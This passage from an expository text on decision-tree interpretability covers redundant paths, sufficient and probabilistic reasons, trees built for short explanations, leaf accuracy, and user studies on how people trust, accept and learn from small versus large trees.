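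Such trees are popular as teaching examples. Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and all of them have at least one redundant path. They also grew trees on 67 data sets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's trees were redundant. The averages hide large differences, as these trees from Interpretable AI show:

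| Data set | Paths | Redundant paths | Share of possible cases on redundant paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Evaluation | 22 | 86% | 89% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 80% | 44% |
| Adult | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| Bank | 57 | 5% | 12% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | 0% |

The last column counts every possible combination of feature values once, so it can differ greatly from the share of real cases.

Trees built by exact solvers also have redundant paths. Between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant in the trees that Izza and colleagues examined from Hu and colleagues' solver and its successor. On the Monk1 data set, Hu and colleagues' fully accurate tree had four redundant paths out of seven, while BinOCT's less accurate tree had two of seven. A tree that scores better on the usual measures can therefore have more redundant paths.

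These counts also miss one kind of redundancy, because they are based on whole features and not individual thresholds. In the yes/no version of the taxiing tree, one path leads to no alert if the plane starts at least 0.5 but less than 2.5 metres out, in the morning. Position and time are both necessary, so the path counts as free of redundancy. But the lower limit of 0.5 metres is unnecessary, since morning planes that start closer than that don't get an alert either.

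### Finding a sufficient reason

A program can find a sufficient reason by trying to drop the facts on the path one at a time. For the applicant with the low income, it first treats the bankruptcy record as unknown. It then goes down the tree, following both answers wherever a fact is unknown, and looks for a leaf labeled "approve". It can't reach the only such leaf because the income is low, so it drops the bankruptcy record for good. It drops missed payments and taxes in the same way. When it tries to drop income, it can reach "approve", so it keeps income and stops.

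Each attempt requires at most one pass through the tree, so the running time grows no faster than the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. In Izza and colleagues' tests, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

The result may depend on the order in which the program tries to drop facts. Suppose only two leaves of a tree have a different class from the case's. The case's age and income each rule out the first leaf, and its age and debts each rule out the second. Age alone is then a sufficient reason. But if the program drops age first, it has to keep both income and debts. Together they are also a sufficient reason, because neither can be dropped, but this reason is twice as long. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard.

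In very deep trees, sufficient reasons can be much shorter than the path. One of ITI's trees for thyroid data had a path of 40 questions, and its sufficient reasons contained five or six features. Part of that reduction may come from merging repeated questions, since ITI often tested the same feature several times on a path.

### The path is visible and the reason is not

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. One reply is that anyone can see the path, but someone has to compute the sufficient reason. To confirm that a low income is enough for a refusal, a reader has to check that no "approve" leaf can be reached with a low income. That means checking one leaf here but could mean hundreds in a larger tree, and a reader who leaves this to a program has to trust the program.

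The reply is strongest for small trees, where readers can often work out which conditions matter, as respondents to the animal survey usually did. In large trees, the path may be too long to take in, and the computation is so quick that the time it takes is hardly an objection.

The path is also a correct explanation in one sense, since its conditions guarantee the prediction. But readers may draw wrong conclusions from the unnecessary conditions. An applicant might think that having no bankruptcies counted against them. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis. They counted conditions and did not test either kind of explanation on readers, so how often readers are misled is unknown.

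A program can show both the full path and a shorter reason. If it searches for the reason only among the conditions on the path, it can print the whole path with the unnecessary conditions in gray.

Neither explanation shows applicants what they would have to change. Suppose an applicant has missed a payment and has a low income. The path ends at the missed payment, which is a sufficient reason on its own. If this person had paid on time, the bank would still have refused the loan because of the income. The applicant needs a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of facts whose change would alter the decision. Here that set contains both the missed payment and the low income. Each leaf with a different class yields at most one such set, so a program can list them all quickly.

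### Shorter reasons that are almost certain

Some sufficient reasons are still long. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) shortens them by giving up some certainty. It accepts a set of facts if at least a proportion δ (delta) of all possible cases with those facts get the same prediction. Setting δ = 1 gives the ordinary guarantee.

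One example is a tree with three features and 32 possible cases. For one case, fixing the first and third features guarantees the prediction. Fixing only the third leaves 16 possible cases, and 15 of them (about 94%) get the same prediction. With a threshold of δ = 0.93, the explanation therefore needs only the third feature.

They tested the idea on seven data sets, with trees of depth 16 or less. The following averages are for cases whose full sufficient reason had more than seven features:

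| Data set | Path | Certain | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 11.1 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Chess endgames | 10.9 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Adult | 12.3 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Letter recognition | 12.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

For spam, accepting 95% cut the average reason by half. For letters, it made almost no difference.

Dropping facts one at a time is less reliable here, because knowing an additional fact can lower the share of cases with the same prediction. A set of facts may fail the test even though a smaller set inside it passes, and the program may stop too early. In experiments, at least 96% of the quick method's results contained no smaller acceptable set, on every data set and at every threshold. Finding the shortest reason of this kind is much harder. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even getting close to the minimum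 length is difficult.

The percentages assume that the features are independent and that all their values are equally common, which can be far from the truth. In the loan example, an approval requires all four facts. If the program leaves one out of the reason, half of the cases that fit the reason are refusals, so even δ = 0.9 doesn't shorten it. But suppose that each problem affects only 2% of real applicants, independently of the others. The bank then approves 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of all applicants. With these frequencies and δ = 0.9, the reason for an approval could be empty, because more than 90% of applicants get approved anyway, and an empty reason doesn't explain the decision.

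### Trees that reuse their features

Another approach is to grow trees whose paths involve fewer features in the first place. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, define the explanation size of a leaf as the number of different features on its path. A path that tests one feature at four thresholds has a depth of four but an explanation size of one. For a whole tree, they use either the largest explanation size of any leaf or the average over cases. (*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) uses the same term for another measure, which for a tree would be the path from root to leaf.)

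Few features and few questions can be conflicting goals. If a tree has to get by with one feature, it may need many thresholds to separate the classes. Souza and colleagues prove that the conflict has limits. For any n training examples that a tree can classify perfectly, some tree has the smallest possible maximum explanation size and a depth of at most

2 × the smallest possible depth + log₂ n.

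With 1,000 examples and a smallest possible depth of 8, that is at most about 26. The proof starts with a tree in which each question has a separate branch for every value of a feature. It then replaces each question with several threshold questions about the same feature, arranged so that branches with many examples take few questions. A second theorem shows that some conflict is unavoidable, because for some data sets, any tree that is shallower by a constant factor needs an explanation size larger by a factor that grows with log n.

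The trees in this proof are impractical to build, so Souza and colleagues also developed a faster program, SER-DT. For each group of examples, it multiplies the number of pairs with different classes by the group's total weight. If any questions at least halve this product in both resulting groups, SER-DT chooses the one with the lowest Gini impurity, after a 3% discount for features already on the path. For example, a feature already on the path with an impurity of 0.205 counts as 0.199 and beats a new feature with 0.200. If no question halves the product in both groups, the program picks a feature and uses two thresholds to isolate the value where most of the mixed pairs remain.

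On 20 data sets, with a maximum depth of six, SER-DT and CART compared as follows:

| | SER-DT | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new cases | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Average explanation size | 2.93 | 3.97 |
| Largest explanation size | 4.69 | 5.19 |

SER-DT's average explanation size was no larger than CART's on any data set. The largest reduction was on credit card defaults, from 4.29 to 1.45, with almost the same accuracy. SER-DT was three percentage points less accurate than CART on letter recognition and more than seven points more accurate on electric motor faults. Souza and colleagues chose the 3% discount after seeing how different discounts affected test accuracy on the same 20 data sets, so the comparison may slightly favor their program.

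Explanation size counts the different features on a path, whether or not they were necessary for the decision. A path never needs to test a yes/no fact twice, so explanation size equals depth in the bank's chain, and the applicant with the low income still has an explanation size of four. SER-DT shortens paths that would otherwise add new features, but it can't remove the redundancy in the chain.

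### Short reasons for both answers

In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) ask which models with yes/no features and two classes have a sufficient reason of at most k facts for every decision. Trees of depth k have this property because every path has at most k conditions. Other models have it too, and some of them would require a much deeper tree to represent.

Suppose another bank approves applicants who have a steady job and no debts, and also those who have a guarantor and collateral. Either pair is a sufficient reason for an approval. A refusal needs one unmet condition from each pair, such as having debts and no collateral. Two facts are therefore always enough to explain a decision, but a tree for this rule needs a depth of four. If the tree tests for a job first and then for debts, an applicant with a job, debts, a guarantor and collateral goes through all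 four tests. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, had already used a rule of this form to show that paths can be much longer than reasons.

Majority votes are similar. In a committee of five, three matching votes settle the result, so three votes are always enough to explain it. But if the first four votes split two to two, a tree has to test the fifth, and its path then includes all five.

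Cooper and colleagues prove that a model has reasons of at most k facts for every decision exactly when both its "yes" and its "no" decisions can be written as lists of alternatives, where each alternative has at most k conditions. The first bank's rule fails this test for any k below four because its approvals need all four facts, although its refusals need only one. Cooper and colleagues also show that each list needs at most k^k alternatives (27 for k = 3), however many features there are.

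To learn such models from data, the program searches only nested formulas. It arranges conditions in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each alternative takes conditions from one or more rows, starting at the left end of each row and without skipping any, up to k conditions in total. This structure also keeps the reasons for "no" short. Any alternative that uses the third condition in a row also uses the first two, so if the first fails, that alternative is already ruled out, whether or not the third fails. A reason for "no" therefore needs at most one failed condition per row, or k in all.

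They compared nested formulas with CART trees of depth k on 11 data sets. For each data set, they learned one formula for the "yes" class and another for the "no" class. At k = 6, the tree was the most accurate on five data sets, one of the formulas was the most accurate on five others, and the remaining data set was a tie. Counting the better of two formulas gives the formulas an advantage, but they still fell well behind on some data sets. On tic-tac-toe positions, for example, the tree reached 92% accuracy and the better formula 79%.

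The formulas usually had fewer than half as many alternatives as the trees had leaves. At k = 4, formulas for the rearrest data averaged 4.2 alternatives, while trees averaged 15.6 leaves. But a formula gives the conditions for only one class, while a tree has leaves for both. To see why they were refused, an applicant given a formula for approvals has to find a failed condition in every alternative. Cooper and colleagues did not test whether readers find this easier than following a path.

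### Leaves that are often wrong

An explanation that contains only necessary conditions can still mislead if the prediction is unreliable. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek point out in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) that people may read each leaf as a rule that generally holds. One tree for the rearrest data predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior offenses will reoffend within two years. That prediction was wrong for 40% of the new cases in that leaf.

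A tree's overall accuracy can hide such leaves, just as a surrogate's overall fidelity can hide a group it describes badly. Nemecek and colleagues therefore measure leaf accuracy, the share of correct predictions in the tree's worst leaf. On the pol data set, a CART tree and a tree from their method had similar overall accuracy, but the CART tree's worst leaf classified 57.1% of its new cases correctly, compared with 86.5% for the worst leaf in their tree.

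Their method searches directly for the tree whose least accurate leaf is as accurate as possible on the training data. It uses mixed-integer optimization, which looks for the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The trees have a maximum depth of four, and every leaf must contain at least 50 training examples. Each search started from a CART tree and ran for up to eight hours on eight processor cores, usually without proving that the result was optimal.

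On a benchmark of 23 data sets, leaf accuracy on new cases averaged 7.09 percentage points higher than with CART. Results on individual data sets ranged from a gain of 18.4 points to a loss of 1.4. But overall accuracy is lower. On the rearrest data, the new tree was less than 65% accurate, compared with almost 67% for CART and more than 68% for XGBoost.

To recover the lost accuracy, Nemecek and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model for the cases in each leaf. On average, the combined model's accuracy came within about one percentage point of XGBoost alone, but its decisions matched the shallow tree's in only 62.3% of cases. In the rest, the path leads to a leaf whose class differs from the combined model's decision, so the path can't explain that decision. The partially interpretable trees of Schwartz and colleagues avoid this problem because each leaf either gives a decision or explicitly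 passes the case on.

Leaf accuracy can also rise without better predictions. Suppose two neighboring leaves both predict "refuse". One is right for 95% of its 900 applicants and the other for 60% of its 100. Merging them raises the accuracy of the worse leaf from 60% to 91.5%, although every applicant gets the same decision as before. The tree still wrongly refuses the 40 people from the smaller leaf, but it no longer shows that their group is hard to predict. Nemecek and colleagues merge neighboring leaves with the same class and note that this often improves the measure. They also did this to the CART trees, so merging alone doesn't explain why their own trees scored better. But a search for the tree with the most accurate worst leaf can still favor trees that never separate such a group. Printing each leaf's accuracy would at least warn readers about the weak leaves a tree does have.

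The same problem affects sufficient reasons, because dropping a condition also merges groups. Suppose that in the first bank's tree, 100 applicants have a low income and no other problem, and 60 of them would default. Another 100 have a low income and at least one other problem, and 90 of them would default. The reason "low income" covers all 200, and refusing them is right in 75% of cases. For an applicant whose only problem is a low income, the default rate that matters is 60%, and finding it requires the three conditions that the sufficient reason left out.

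## Do people trust, accept and learn from smaller trees?

People don't consistently find shorter explanations more convincing, and in some experiments they prefer longer ones. A reader may also follow a model without believing it, learning from it or noticing when it is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from studies of single rules and of models other than trees. None of the experiments below measured whether a smaller tree helps readers catch its mistakes.

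*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes three qualities of a model. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days is very easy to apply, but it contradicts what people know about the weather. Similarly, a single-leaf tree that predicts "refuse" for every loan applicant is as comprehensible as a tree can be, but few people would accept it as an account of how a bank decides on loans.

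### Short rules and long rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules online and asked which rule in each pair they found more plausible, and how strongly. The two rules covered about the same number of cases and were about equally reliable, but one had more conditions. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, one ring, a brown spore print and a smooth stalk above the ring. Ordinary people could understand the rules but not easily check them.

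The whole project collected almost 3,000 judgments from 390 people. The experiment on length accounted for 1,002 of them:

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

A positive correlation means people tended to prefer the longer rule. The correlations for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant, and the other two were close to zero. Short rules had no advantage in any of the four subjects.

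The evidence that people prefer long rules is weaker than it looks from the number of judgments. The highest correlation comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treats every judgment as a separate data point. If the long rules in a few of those pairs happened to mention especially convincing properties, 25 people per pair would have favored them for those properties rather than for their length.

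### Why extra conditions can persuade

One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The longer description sounded more like Linda. A rule with more conditions may likewise seem to describe a typical poisonous mushroom better.

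People may also misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not just the colleagues who were also friends. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each new condition makes it cover more cases, when it can only cover fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with new test questions that participants could answer correctly only if they understood "and" in its logical sense. The correlation for mushrooms fell from 0.37 to 0.28 but remained significant, and the one for cities was no longer significant. Misreading therefore seems to explain only some of the preference.

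Longer rules also have more chances to include a condition that impresses the reader. In a further experiment, rules seemed more plausible if they contained conditions that people considered relevant, and a single highly relevant condition could be enough. Suppose a reader finds one condition in five clearly relevant. A rule with one condition then has a 20% chance of including a relevant one, and a rule with four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). Familiar names could have a similar effect, since people often assume that a city they have heard of is larger than one they haven't. The results on familiarity pointed in the expected direction for two subjects but were not significant. The weak evidence effect is a bias in the opposite direction, in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe it less.

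Another of the biases matters when a tree is shown with statistics next to its leaves. When participants saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, a higher success rate made a rule more plausible, but wider coverage did not. Readers might therefore trust a leaf that was right for all four of its training examples more than one that was right for 360 out of 400. But a leaf that is right 60% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of getting four out of four right. Since small leaves are common near the bottom of a large tree, a reader who ignores the number of examples may trust the tree's least reliable parts too much.

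### Why a path may not persuade like a long rule

Some of the long rules in the experiment came from a program that favors a different kind of condition from the ones tree programs look for. Michalski described this difference as one between discriminative and characteristic rules. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is discriminative, because that one fact separates elephants from other animals. A characteristic rule describes elephants more fully by listing what they have in common, such as their size, gray skin, big ears and tusks.

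The mushroom data show the same contrast. The single condition "foul odor" identifies 2,160 poisonous mushrooms without an error. A rule with five conditions, among them a white veil, closely spaced gills and no bruises, identifies 2,192, also without an error, and it describes a type of mushroom. Tree programs usually choose the question that best separates the classes, so a long path may instead describe whatever mushrooms remain after earlier splits, such as those with "no foul odor, no green spores and no scaly stalk". Such a path could be as long as the five-condition rule but much less convincing.

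Extra conditions also make more work for readers in a tree than in a single rule, because each new yes/no question adds a leaf to check. But the branches of a tree show that a case must meet all the conditions on its path, so readers may be less likely to misread "and". Fürnkranz and colleagues suspect that people might prefer trees to written rules for this reason, but they did not test it.

Some evidence suggests that experts can find a tree's rules too short. In a 1993 study by the computer scientist Igor Kononenko, doctors rejected a tree program's rules for this reason. They preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute for or against a diagnosis. Allahyari and Lavesson's students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment contracts, which they were expected to know about, and smaller models easier when it was contact lenses, which were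 unfamiliar. People who know a subject may find additional conditions informative rather than burdensome.

A tree can satisfy such readers without getting bigger. Gamberger and Lavrač added "supporting factors" to their medical rules. These are properties that differ strongly between the classes but aren't needed in the rule. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with them. A tree could list typical properties beside each leaf in the same way, as long as readers can see that the decision doesn't depend on them.

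### The mushroom trees

A very small tree may be easy to follow because it contains little information. Schaaf and colleagues simplify neural networks during training so that small trees can imitate them. They compare two surrogate trees for the mushroom data. One tests only whether the mushroom has no odor. The other has an average path length of 6.1 and shows how combinations of features lead to a prediction.

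Anyone can apply the odor tree, but it leaves out distinctions that matter to a mushroom picker. It has to put mushrooms that smell of anise in the same leaf as those that smell foul. That leaf presumably predicts "poisonous", because the foul ones are numerous and all poisonous, but the anise rule in the plausibility experiment classified anise-smelling mushrooms as edible. A reader of the larger tree could also see which features come near the root and which matter only in combination with others.

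Schaaf and colleagues conclude that complexity and comprehensibility are not the same, and that a model that is too simple is "scarcely meaningful". They judged this by looking at the two trees themselves and did not test any readers. Whether a tree is too simple also depends on whether the reader wants to learn about the data or about the network. Their training method can make the network itself very simple. In one test on the mushroom data, the surrogate trees used 1.4 questions on average and their fidelity rounded to 100%. A tree that small describes such a network almost completely, even though it leaves out a lot about mushrooms.

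They propose studies with different groups of users, including experts in the subject. Researchers could show the odor tree to some people and the larger tree to others, take the trees away, and ask everyone to classify new mushrooms and name the features that matter. Separate questions could test what people had learned about the network. A third group could see a tree the same size as the larger one but with mostly uninformative questions. If this group felt as well informed as the people who saw the useful large tree but learned less, the feeling would come from the tree's size rather than its content.

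### Feeling informed about heart disease

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues compared how well people thought they understood a tree with what they had learned from it. They built four trees with 6 to 10 leaves that predict a patient's risk of coronary heart disease. Participants read explanations in words rather than seeing the trees as diagrams. A local explanation gave only the path for one patient. A global explanation listed all the tree's rules for high risk and indicated which one applied to the patient.

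The researchers recruited 50 people online and analyzed the answers of 49. Each person saw both kinds of explanation, for an easier and a harder tree, and a list of important features from SHAP, a common method for explaining single predictions. Before each explanation, participants chose the features they expected the model to use. Afterwards, they chose again and rated the explanation. Scores below run from 0 to 1.

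| | Local, 6 leaves | Local, 9 leaves | Global, 6 leaves | Global, 10 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Change in chosen features | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Errors in chosen features | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Participants' picture of the model changed by about the same amount with local and global explanations. Their ratings of understanding did not differ significantly either. However, they made more errors with global explanations than with local ones, and more with harder trees. People who read about the ten-leaf tree gave the highest average rating for understanding and made the most errors.

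Participants also rated local explanations almost as high as global ones when asked whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. That is surprisingly high, because a local explanation shows a single path, which gives little information about patients who don't follow it. The ratings suggest that a short explanation can leave people overconfident about the rest of the model.

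The error scores should be interpreted with some caution. For a global explanation, the correct answer included every feature in the tree, while for a local one it included only those on the path, so readers of global explanations had more to remember. Some answers counted as errors may also have reflected good reasoning. In one sample explanation, a patient is at high risk because of his weight and alcohol consumption, "even if" he is not a heavy smoker. That tree would also classify him as high risk if he smoked heavily, so smoking is not part of the sufficient reason for his result. In the harder trees, about half the participants or more left out features that came after "even if", which the study counted as a mistake.

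Preferences varied a lot. Sivaprasad and colleagues sorted the participants into 11 who strongly preferred local explanations, 16 who strongly preferred global ones, and 22 who slightly preferred global ones. They sorted by the participants' own ratings, so the groups were bound to differ somewhat. Over 80% of the participants were 30 or younger, while the trees were for patients aged 60 and over. Patients might read an explanation of their own risk more carefully.

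### Noticing when a model is wrong

The largest experiments on catching mistakes used linear models instead of trees. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used two or eight features, and people either saw the weight of each feature or only the prediction. The predictions were the same in almost every case, so differences in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

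People were best at guessing a model's prediction when the model was visible and used two features. In the first two experiments, they were worst when it was visible and used eight. Simplicity therefore helped people follow a model they could see inside. But on ordinary apartments, they relied on the simple visible model no more than on the hidden one with eight features, although relying on either would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they said they were more confident in the simple model, but their estimates didn't reflect this.

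The third experiment measured reliance more directly, as

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate / initial distance from the model's prediction.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the simple visible model and the complex hidden one.

To test whether people notice mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The number of features seemed to make little difference.

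This disadvantage disappeared under two conditions. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those with a visible model then corrected it about as much as the others. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and again there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the visible model distracted people from the apartment.

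They warn that results for decision trees could differ. A tree shows a few questions at a time instead of a row of weights, which might be less distracting. But a small tree that uses only bathrooms and floor area gives the reader no reason to look at the bedrooms, while a larger tree might. Either tree could come with a warning when a case looks unlike the training data.

Catching a mistake in a single case also differs from finding a weakness in advance. The researchers could choose such an awkward apartment because they had seen the large weight for bathrooms. An engineer could likewise find a bad rule by reviewing a small tree before anyone uses it, even if a busy user would later miss the rule's effects.

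### Persuasion is not understanding

The finding that people sometimes prefer long rules does not defeat the case for small models. In the plausibility experiment, the long and short rules were about equally reliable, so the extra conditions persuaded some people without improving the predictions. A program that maximized plausibility could add conditions only because they make a rule more convincing. For example, it might keep unnecessary conditions on a loan applicant's path, which could make the explanation seem more thorough but the decision harder to understand.

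Even when people are asked directly which of two things is easier to understand, their answers may partly reflect taste. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied a different task, in which a computer packs items of various sizes into bins. They showed 73 people pairs of equally good solutions and asked which was easier to understand. People tended to choose solutions with simple bin contents, solutions close to the result of packing the largest items first, and displays that listed bins and items in order of size. The ordered display had the largest effect, although sorting a display doesn't change the solution. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate understanding from superficial preference, and suggest testing whether people can find errors in a solution or adapt it.

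Trust ratings have a similar weakness. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning by language models, some of which contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and those who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as when the reasoning was flawless. Qian and colleagues asked participants for only one overall trust rating after four predictions about the Ms. Pac-Man tree, which can't show whether people trust a tree less when it is wrong.

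In the experiment with language models, readers were much better at detecting contradictions and invented facts than omissions. This is another reason to be cautious about favoring small trees. A tree that is too small misleads mainly by omission, as the odor tree does with anise, and readers can't tell from its neat appearance that anything is missing.
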